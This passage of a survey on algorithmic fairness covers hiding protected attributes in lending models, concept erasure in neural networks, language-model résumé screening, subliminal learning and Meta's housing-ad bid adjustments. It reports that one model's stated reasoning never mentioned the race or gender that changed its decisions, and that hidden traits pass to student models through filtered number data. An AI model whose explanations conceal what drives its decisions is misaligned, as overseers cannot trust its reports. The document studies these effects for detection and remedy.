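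Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed an early method for removing proxy effects without banning the contentious variables outright, and tried it on data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) gives a simple formula for the neutralizing step. It takes the full model's prediction ŷ(x, z) for inputs x and each possible value z of the attribute, and averages over z:

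neutralized prediction for x = Σ Pr(Z = z) × ŷ(x, z).

In the hiring example this is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 60, so every applicant gets 55.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, call their method "train then mask". They first train the most accurate model possible on all the inputs, including the protected attribute. They then set that attribute to the same value for everyone, for example by treating every applicant as male. Finally, they add the same constant to every score, choosing the one that makes decisions most accurate on a separate set of data. On several real datasets, this improved fairness by their measure with a very small loss of accuracy.

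It matters when the company hides the field, for much the same reason that it matters whether a robot keeps learning while a rule is in force. Hiding the field during training shifts weight to the proxies and so produces a different model. If the company hides it only after training, the weights are already fixed, and the rule acts as a safety layer on an unchanged model.

The method has several limits. The proof by Ghili and colleagues assumes that the attribute shifts a person's score without changing how the other inputs combine. If a year of experience predicts more for men than for women, a model that treats everyone as male will score women by a formula that fits men. Training must also distinguish the attribute from its proxies. If the neighbourhood flag matched the group every time, no amount of data would show which of them caused the 10-point penalty. Even if the match were weaker,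 some common training methods, such as ridge regression, tend to spread weight over all the inputs that are correlated with the outcome, so some of the penalty could stay on the flag after masking. Tschantz uses such a method as an example of a model that would rely on a proxy even if it also had the attribute.

Removing a protected attribute also does not undo disadvantages already present in the other inputs. If discrimination has left women with fewer years of experience, a model that rewards experience will still rate them lower.

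Neutralizing also gives up *calibration*, the property that predictions match actual outcomes on average within each group. In the hiring example, everyone gets a 55, although the managers' ratings averaged 50 for group A and 60 for everyone else. This is an improvement because the 10-point gap came from prejudice, but it would be an error if the gap reflected a real difference, such as in how often people repay loans.

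The method can matter a good deal in practice. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* tested two corrections for proxy effects on data from New York City's pretrial system, where algorithms can help decide whom to detain before trial. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained, compared with commonly used algorithms that exclude race but include variables correlated with it.

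### What happened when lenders left out gender

In the examples so far, past decisions penalized the hidden attribute, but in lending, gender can count in women's favour. INSEAD Knowledge gives an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as good a credit risk as a man with five. A lender that knows the applicants' gender can approve both, but one that doesn't has to treat everyone with three years of experience alike. If most past borrowers were men, it will refuse all of these applicants, including the creditworthy women.

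The same formula applies when women are better risks, by g points, than men with otherwise identical applications. A model without gender credits them with only g × R² of those points. A small R² is desirable when the g points come from prejudice, but here it means the model misses most of a real difference. The average error is also larger for the smaller group. The best model's errors cancel out across all borrowers, so if women make up 20% of borrowers, the average error for women is four times as large as the average error for men.

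Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, studied the effect by training models on a large public dataset from Home Credit, an international lender, under three simulated legal regimes. The most permissive, like Singapore's, lets lenders collect gender and use it. The middle one, like those of Canada and the European Union, lets them collect it but not use it as an input to the models used for individual decisions. The strictest, like that of the United States, forbids both.

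Leaving gender out of a lending model's inputs increased discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8 and cut profit by about 0.25%, according to an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers. The measure of discrimination compares men and women by positive predictive value, the share of approvals that turn out to be correct, and not by how many get loans.

The R² formula describes omitted-variable bias, in which the remaining inputs absorb part of the missing variable's effect. Kelley and colleagues found that this bias drove discrimination in traditional statistical models such as logistic regression. In machine-learning models, they traced the discrimination to the training procedure, which constructed and selected different features when gender was missing from the data. The machine-learning models were still less discriminatory than the traditional ones, as well as more accurate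 and more profitable.

The model trained without the gender field did not recover most of what it had lost, even though the other variables in the data could predict an applicant's gender with up to 91% accuracy. This may be because its training rewards it for predicting repayment, and the procedure can discard features that would have revealed gender. When the researchers trained a second model to predict gender and gave its prediction to the lending model, discrimination fell by almost 70% and profit rose by 0.15%. This fix deliberately builds a strong proxy for gender, which is what critics of unawareness worry about. A lender would also need gender data to train the second model, and INSEAD Knowledge suggests that an international firm could use data from a country that allows lenders to collect it.

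Kelley and colleagues also tried rebalancing the training data by removing some men or increasing the number of women. This reduced discrimination too, but it had a drawback. In INSEAD Knowledge's example, the rebalanced model approves everyone with three years of experience, including the men who are poor risks.

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, examined 79,251 personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. The platform's software set interest rates without using race or gender. If it had priced risk correctly, loans to each group should have earned roughly the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women were paying too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%, so Black borrowers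 were apparently paying too little.

Men and Black borrowers were among the riskiest groups but still brought in lower returns, so the pattern did not fit a cautious lender who demands higher returns from riskier groups. These borrowers also did not seem to be simply better at shopping around, since the pattern persisted when the researchers estimated returns as though everyone had accepted the first offer.

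The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same inputs. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, but a lender that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen almost no reason to include race and gender. Overall accuracy rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

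The researchers estimate that the correction would raise women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points, but lower Black applicants' approval rate by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points, because hiding gender had hurt women while hiding race had helped Black borrowers. Whether the benefit to Black borrowers is a flaw depends on whether fairness means charging the same price for the same risk or reducing differences between groups.

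The study also shows redundant encoding. The lender was not allowed to record race or gender, so the platform estimated them for the audit from applicants' names and, for race, also from where they lived. Regulators use the same method for race. Its errors may have led the study to understate the racial differences.

### The case for hiding the attribute

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) defend removing protected attributes, though not as a complete solution. They compared models with and without a protected attribute (sex, race or citizenship, depending on the data) on two US Census datasets and one Swiss employment dataset. Leaving the attribute out reduced *disparate impact* (here, the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions) by 15% to 80%. Accuracy never fell by more than 1%, and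 in some cases it rose.

A model can exaggerate a difference that is already in the data. Logistic regression, a widely used method, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of everyone in the disadvantaged group and then converts the score to a probability. The same subtraction that lowers a probability from 95% to 90% lowers one of 68% to 50%, the cutoff many systems use between yes and no. In a small model that predicted whether people in New York earned at least $50,000, a man needed an associate's degree for a positive prediction, while a woman needed a master's. Removing sex from the model reduced its accuracy only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

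Höltgen and Oliver also considered an Austrian algorithm for deciding which job seekers should get expensive training. The published model subtracted points from women's scores, and further points for care obligations, which it counted only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the lowest group, which was not eligible for the training. Officials defended the algorithm as reflecting real chances in the labour market, but after a long controversy it had still not gone into use. Höltgen and Oliver did not have access to the Austrian data, so they built similar models on the Swiss dataset. When gender was an input, one type of model, based on decision trees, put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the lowest group. Without gender, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%. Removing gender barely changed how well the model ranked job seekers by risk.

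These findings conflict less with the lending studies than they first appear to. Kelley and colleagues and Coots and colleagues examined whether a model judged each group's risk correctly, while Höltgen and Oliver examined how often each group got a favourable decision. The data also differed in a way that the R² formula predicts. Hiding an attribute shrinks the difference the model would otherwise attach to it. Women in the income data earned less than men with the same education, so hiding sex raised their predictions relative to men's. In the lending data, women were better risks than men with similar applications, so hiding gender took away an advantage.

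Unawareness also works well for the purpose lawmakers originally had in mind. As Coots and colleagues explain, US fair-lending law took shape about fifty years ago, when people usually applied for loans in person and an individual loan officer decided whether to lend and at what price. The main fear was that the officer would treat women or minority applicants worse, so forbidding any use of race or sex was a natural response. Dwork and colleagues list the same kind of open discrimination first among the practices they want to prevent. A model that never receives an applicant's sex cannot apply a rule such as "refuse women" unless it can infer sex from its other inputs.

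There is also a procedural argument for removing the attribute. Many people think two applicants who submit identical information should get the same decision, whatever their sex. Ghili and colleagues make this requirement one of the two parts of their definition of fairness, and any model that doesn't receive the protected attribute satisfies it. The New York income model violated it for men and women with the same degree. A ban on using the attribute as an input is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can read the list of inputs, whereas detecting a proxy may require access to the model's internal calculations.

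Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, argued in MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) that if the law allowed lenders to use race and gender to correct their models, some would use them to discriminate, and regulators would find it very hard to tell the two uses apart. He also worried that a correction based on gender could harm nonbinary and transgender applicants.

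But a list of inputs shows only whether a company used the attribute directly. In 2019 Apple Card refused to raise a woman's credit limit, even though her husband's was 20 times as high and, according to INSEAD Knowledge, she had the better credit record. New York's financial regulator found no violation of fair-lending law, because the company had not used gender in developing its algorithms. The company's model could still have misjudged women's risk, as the model studied by Coots and colleagues apparently did.

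Detecting such errors requires knowing which applicants are women. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law-review article, notes that throwing away demographic data makes bias harder to find and can make it worse. Prince and Schwarcz list mandatory collection and disclosure of such data among their possible remedies. A lender can keep the attribute for audits but withhold it from the model that makes the decisions. The Canadian and European rules in Kelley and colleagues' simulation would allow this.

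## Removing a concept from internal representations or training data

A bank can delete the field for sex from a loan application, but a résumé or a tweet has no such field. The clues to an author's gender or race lie in the wording, and a neural network can pick them up while learning something unrelated. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, examined DeepMoji, a network that had learned from 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji suits a sentence. Using only DeepMoji's internal representation of a tweet, a new classifier predicted the author's race correctly 84.7% of the time and gender 67.2% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. (The race labels were themselves estimates, based on dialect and location.)

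To hide gender from such a network, engineers have to remove it from the network's internal representations or its training data.

### Projecting out a direction

A network represents a résumé as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which engineers can treat as a point in space. If they average the points for men's résumés and the points for women's, the line between the two averages gives a direction that helps predict gender. The simplest edit removes each point's position along that direction:

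h′ = h − (h · u)u,

where h is the representation, u is a vector of length 1 in the chosen direction, and h · u measures how far h lies along it.

Suppose the network uses only two numbers per résumé. Men's résumés average (2, 1.5) and women's average (−2, −1.5). Dividing the difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives u = (0.8, 0.6). A résumé at (3, 1) lies 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 units along u. Subtracting 3u, which is (2.4, 1.8), moves it to (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting each group average's own component along u moves both averages to (0, 0).

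The edit also removes anything else that lies in that direction. If the first number partly reflects years of experience, some of that information goes too, so it helps to change the points as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest change, in the least-squares sense, that makes the group averages equal. For a concept with two values, their formula reduces to

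h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) ÷ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers all average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated, this is the simple projection above, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves. Otherwise each point still moves along δ, but the distance depends mostly on the numbers that separate the groups reliably.

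### What linear erasure guarantees

A linear predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Belrose and colleagues prove that if the group averages are equal, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant predictor, which gives the same output for everyone. This is true for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy loss commonly used to train classifiers. The converse also holds, so equal averages are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure.

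The proof assumes a convex loss, so a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average prediction equals the prediction for the group's average point. If both groups have the same average point, a constant predictor that outputs the prediction for that point does at least as well as the linear predictor.

But groups with equal averages can still differ. Suppose erasure leaves one number for each person, which is 0 for every woman and either −1 or +1, equally often, for men. Both groups average 0, yet a predictor can tell every man from every woman by squaring the number, which gives 1 for men and 0 for women.

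*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative if someone uses it to rank people. For example, a score could be 0 for every man, 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups again average 0, but a randomly chosen woman outranks a randomly chosen man 90% of the time.

The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could in principle recover information about the concept that a linear edit leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply their edit at every layer in turn. They also cite evidence that networks tend to store features along linear directions, in which case nonlinear erasure may not be necessary.

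### Concepts that came back

Before LEACE, researchers had already found that concepts could survive apparently successful removal. In Elazar and Goldberg's main experiment, one network learned to judge the sentiment of tweets while a second, the adversary, learned to predict the author's race from the first network's representation. The first network was trained both to judge sentiment well and to make the adversary fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance.

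The researchers then froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. It predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so the training had removed only some of the information about race. A likely reason is that the first network only had to keep one particular adversary at chance while both were changing, which it could have done by moving the information into a form that this adversary could not yet detect.

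Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. An earlier debiasing method had removed the position of supposedly neutral words along a "he" versus "she" direction. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender bias, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the rest. It correctly identified whether a word had originally leaned male or female 88.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% before the edit. "Nurse" was no longer closer to words for women, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The earlier method lacked LEACE's guarantee because it had estimated its direction from only ten pairs of words, so a linear classifier may also have been able to recover some of the remaining bias.

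Newer methods try to prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering an erased concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that the best earlier methods still let such classifiers recover gender or race at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, brought recovery close to chance by minimizing a measure of dependence that reaches zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. It often made the representation less useful for other tasks, though the loss was smaller with more capable language models.

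*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that removes a concept while losing less of the other information. The paper tests it on short biographies, removing gender and trying to keep profession. An encoder compresses the original representation, and a decoder rebuilds it from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the compressed version does not need to contain it, and a penalty pushes the encoder to drop whatever gender information remains. With representations from BERT, an older language model, classifiers recovered gender about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. At a similar level of gender recovery, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56% to 61%.

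Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is exactly independent of gender, but training may not achieve either condition. The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender. If a profession is mostly male, knowing someone's profession reveals something about their gender, so no method can remove all information about gender while keeping all information about profession. Using representations from a Llama model, classifiers recovered profession about 81% of the time, but also gender about 63% of the time.

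### Editing a model that screens résumés

An employer may care more about whether race changes who gets an interview than about whether a model represents race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this by giving language models real résumés and changing only the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked, and the four open models' interview rates differed by race by no more than about 2 percentage points.

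The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even with the same instructions against bias. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed the diversity language from one company's description.

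Asking three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the racial gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias.

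For the open models, whose internal activity they could edit, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial examples. At every layer, they then moved each representation v to a neutral position along each direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. In the two-number example, b is 0, so this is the same as the simple projection. In some of the models, setting the position to zero instead did so much damage that they could no longer give valid answers.

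| | Racial or gender gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple task, instructions against bias | under about 2 points |
| Realistic details, same instructions | up to 12 points |
| Realistic details, instructions and internal edit | usually under 1 point, always under 2.5 |

The edit also worked when résumés signalled race through a college rather than a name. The unedited models favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap. It lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

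This is good evidence that an internal edit can be more reliable than an instruction, at least for the two directions the researchers had identified. It doesn't show that the edit removed race from the representation, but that was not the aim.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Engineers can also try to remove a concept from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported one way this can fail, which they named *subliminal learning*. It can happen when one language model, the student, is trained on text written by another, the teacher.

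Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the basic experiment:

1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as wolves.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train the student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
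5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with its standard system prompt (general instructions that come before the conversation), although it had been given no text about wolves. The share reached 97.9% with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT.

The trait can also pass through several models in a row. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a student on numbers the teacher generated. They used that student's numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, and continued this way for ten generations. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first generation of students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. These averages come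 from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because an unusually large share of the teacher's answers passed the filter, so other teachers might give different rates.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly Jd, where J describes how outputs respond to small changes in parameters. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by εJᵀJd, where ε is a small step size. The overlap between this step and d is

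d · (εJᵀJd) = ε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, even if the prompt is only about numbers. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the argument no longer applies.

In practice, a shared starting point helps a great deal in passing a teacher's bias to a student, but it isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain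 of 0.8 points among them. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

Removing the trait from the teacher's internal activity worked better than filtering its output. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity mostly along one direction. When they kept the instruction but removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference.

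These experiments used data written by a model that has the trait. Removing dangerous material from human-written text before training is a different case, because that text doesn't come from a teacher model whose traits could be transmitted.

### Testing what remains

All these methods can be tested by training a new predictor on whatever remains after the removal and checking whether it can recover the concept. Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has *leaked* if such a predictor beats chance, and that it is *guarded* if nobody can train one that does. A single failed attempt therefore can't establish that an attribute is guarded, so testers should try several kinds of predictor, including nonlinear ones.

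A classifier's success can also come from unbalanced data. If men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, a classifier could guess gender just by detecting sentiment, so Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their new classifier on balanced data. A leak also doesn't prove that the model uses the attribute, just as a zip code can reveal race without a lender using it as a proxy for race.

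For filtered training data, the new predictor should be a copy of the model that developers plan to train. Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the numbers, but none of their methods detected the trait, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026). A copy of the student's original model can acquire the trait from the same numbers, revealing that they carried it.

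Asking that copy a few questions may not reveal a trait it has inherited. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt used in training, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the teacher's direction on every test question. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits by comparing the changes in a student's weights with directions that the original model associates with particular words. This method requires the original model but not the training data.

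## Meta's housing ads, from removed features to adjusted bids

Outsiders can rarely test a company's safety layer, but anyone can buy an ad on Facebook. Researchers have bought ads to test two layers that Meta, formerly Facebook, added to its advertising system. The first removed demographic fields from the inputs. The second adjusts each ad's bids until men and women, and different racial groups, see it in roughly the intended proportions.

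### How Meta chooses who sees an ad

An advertiser chooses a target audience, such as adults in one city. Whenever one of these people is about to see an ad, Meta runs an automatic auction among all the ads that target that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks them:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

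The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to equal numbers of men and women. The bid is 100 cents per click and the quality score is 1. If the model predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click, the ad is worth 3 for a woman and 2 for a man. If the best rival ad is always worth 2.5, the landlord's ad wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men, so only women see it even though the targeting was neutral.

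Real ads show a milder version of this. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues targeted several job ads at the same audience, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender and age. Women made up 72% of the people shown an ad for supermarket jobs, while men made up 66% of those shown an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence.

### Removing the demographic fields

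In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers exclude protected groups from housing ads. Facebook settled a year later and agreed to change a tool called Lookalike Audiences. An advertiser gives this tool a list of people, such as current customers, and it finds other users who resemble them. For housing, employment and credit ads, Facebook replaced it with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and the "interested in" field. The new tool applied fairness through unawareness on a very large scale, but it still matched people by their online behaviour.

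Sapiezynski and colleagues used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with a known makeup, for example all women. From each list they created one Lookalike audience and one Special Ad audience, then ran the same ad to both and compared who saw it.

With a list of women, the ad's viewers were 96.1% women through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% women through Special Ad Audiences. With a list of men, they were over 99% men through Lookalike Audiences and over 95% men through Special Ad Audiences. Both tools also followed the age of the list, and lists of people aged 18 to 24 led to viewers with an average age of about 22.

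Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers estimated how many North Carolina voters of known race fell into each audience. A Special Ad audience built from Black voters included about 62% of a large sample of Black voters and 12% of a similar sample of white voters. For the Lookalike audience, the figures were 61% and 16%. This evidence is weaker because most people in these audiences did not appear in the voter records.

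The researchers also tried the tool as an employer might, by asking for people similar to Facebook's own staff. Men made up 88% of the people shown the resulting job ad, compared with 54% when the starting list was random.

Removing the fields probably achieved so little because the tool could still pick out women by their online behaviour, an example of redundant encoding. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not think Facebook had built the tool incorrectly or broken its agreement.

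Even a perfectly balanced Special Ad audience would not have fixed the problem in the auction, because the tool only decided who was eligible to see an ad. The supermarket and artificial intelligence ads above both used the same Special Ad audience.

### Adjusting the bids

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over its housing ads and settled the case at the same time. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty, stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and build what became the Variance Reduction System.

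This system compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more. An *impression* is one showing of an ad. If Eg is group g's share of all impressions in the eligible audience, and Dg is its share of this ad's impressions, then

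variance = ½ × Σ |Eg − Dg|,

where the sum runs over the groups. (This is a different quantity from variance in statistics.) Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each make up 0.5 of the eligible audience, but men receive 0.4 of the ad's impressions and women 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, so the system would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men.

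It does this by changing bids, as Meta's engineers explain in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). When a housing ad enters an auction, a trained controller decides whether to multiply its bid up or down for this viewer. In the landlord's case, multiplying the bid by 1.6 for men raises the ad's value from 2 to 2.6, so it beats the rival. Multiplying the bid by 0.7 for women lowers the ad's value from 3 to 2.4, so it loses. The real system uses one fixed multiplier for all increases, large enough to lift a housing ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time.

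The controller receives the direction of the ad's current gap and a list of numbers that another model computes from the viewer's data, with the demographic fields left out. It never receives the viewer's gender or race. In training, it gains a point for each impression that goes to an underserved group and loses one for each that goes to an overserved group. To earn points, it has to infer from those numbers which group each viewer probably belongs to, so the second layer depends on the same redundant encoding that made the first layer ineffective.

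Meta still needs demographic data to measure the gap. It uses the gender in people's profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes, then adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

Timmaraju and colleagues classify the system as post-processing because it adjusts the auction without retraining the model that predicts clicks. In a two-week trial, it cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for race. A version that could raise bids but not lower them cut the share by 54% for gender and 30% for race.

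The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met every target from May to August 2024.

| Housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Gender variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
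| Race variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It checked Meta's method on invented users and recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. But it ran no ads of its own, which Imana and colleagues point out limited its ability to check the totals.

### An outside test

Imana and colleagues ran six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They ran two copies of each for 24 hours on a budget of $20, one with the label "housing", which switches the system on, and one without. They did not use real housing ads because Meta requires those to carry the label. Repeating this with three audiences gave 18 comparisons for race and 18 for gender.

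Race variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 comparisons without the system.

The researchers could not see the eligible ratios Meta uses, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. This may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. But their estimate for race, 42% Black and 58% white, was close to the makeup of the accounts that Meta matched to their lists, which was 43% Black and 57% white. The drop in race variance therefore seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

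This gives some support to a claim by Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company. He told ProPublica after the settlement that eliminating algorithmic bias had never been "a question of feasibility" but one of will.

Meta also chose to extend the system to employment and credit ads, for which it had no legal targets to meet. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the share was 55% to 60%, not far from the 60% to 65% it reached with no label. The test covered only one ad, shown to three audiences, but in each case the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing.

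### Fewer people reached

An ad's *reach* is the number of different people who see it. In the 36 comparisons, turning the system on lowered reach by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. The system could have this effect by raising bids for people who are less likely to click, or by lowering bids and losing auctions the ad would otherwise have won.

The variance figure can also improve because fewer people see the ad. Suppose 600 women and 400 men see an ad once each, and the eligible audience is half women. The system could close the gap by showing the ad to 100 more men and 100 fewer women. It could also show the ad to 200 fewer women, which brings the variance to zero without reaching any more men. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off is called *leveling down*. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*,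 points out that no group benefits from it.

The settlement permits leveling down, or reducing an ad's reach for both groups, because it does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same. Imana and colleagues tested for this with the hair-product ad, which they expected to go mainly to Black women when the system was off. In four of six comparisons, the system reduced reach for both groups, such as Black and white users. Six comparisons are too few to show how common this is, especially because the two copies of each ad went to different audiences.

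The measure has two other gaps. It counts impressions rather than people, so if an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, its gender variance is zero when the eligible audience is evenly split. It also counts every ad equally, however many impressions it gets. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues studied about 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms as a rough guide to housing ads, and the 19% with the most impressions accounted for 79% of the total. The researchers say the terms would allow Meta to let the largest ads exceed the limit, but they do not claim that it has done so.

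Neither the settlement's targets nor the controller's reward includes reach or cost, so neither protects them, just as nothing protected well-being in the content recommender. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by reach and setting separate targets for large and small ads. They also suggest requiring that the system not reduce an ad's total impressions.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, budget splitting. They divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5 each, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, budget splitting reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

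The method gives each group its own budget, so click predictions still influence which Black men see the ad but can't shift money from Black men to white women. Meta's system instead uses one budget for all viewers, then adjusts the bids to move delivery back towards balance.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. Imana and colleagues report reach and cost for the split campaigns but no variance figures, so their experiment does not establish whether splitting would meet the settlement's targets. It does show that much of the lost reach came from how Meta built its system and was not a necessary result of reaching a mixed audience.

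A landlord could not easily copy the method, because most advertisers don't know the race of the people they target, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options that describe protected groups. Meta could do the splitting itself, using the estimates it already makes. With two genders and the four racial categories in the settlement, each ad would need eight budgets, and every further attribute would multiply that number.

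The Justice Department announced the targets in January 2023 and said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. The bid adjustments don't change the click predictions, so if Meta switched the adjustments off, the skew would probably return to the level Imana and colleagues measured in their unlabelled ads.

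## How masking, replacing and resampling change a fixed policy

Meta's bid adjustments and the budget-splitting method both used the same click predictions, but splitting the budget reached more people. A rule's effect depends partly on how engineers attach it to the policy, especially on what the software does when the policy outputs a forbidden action.

### Four ways to attach a rule

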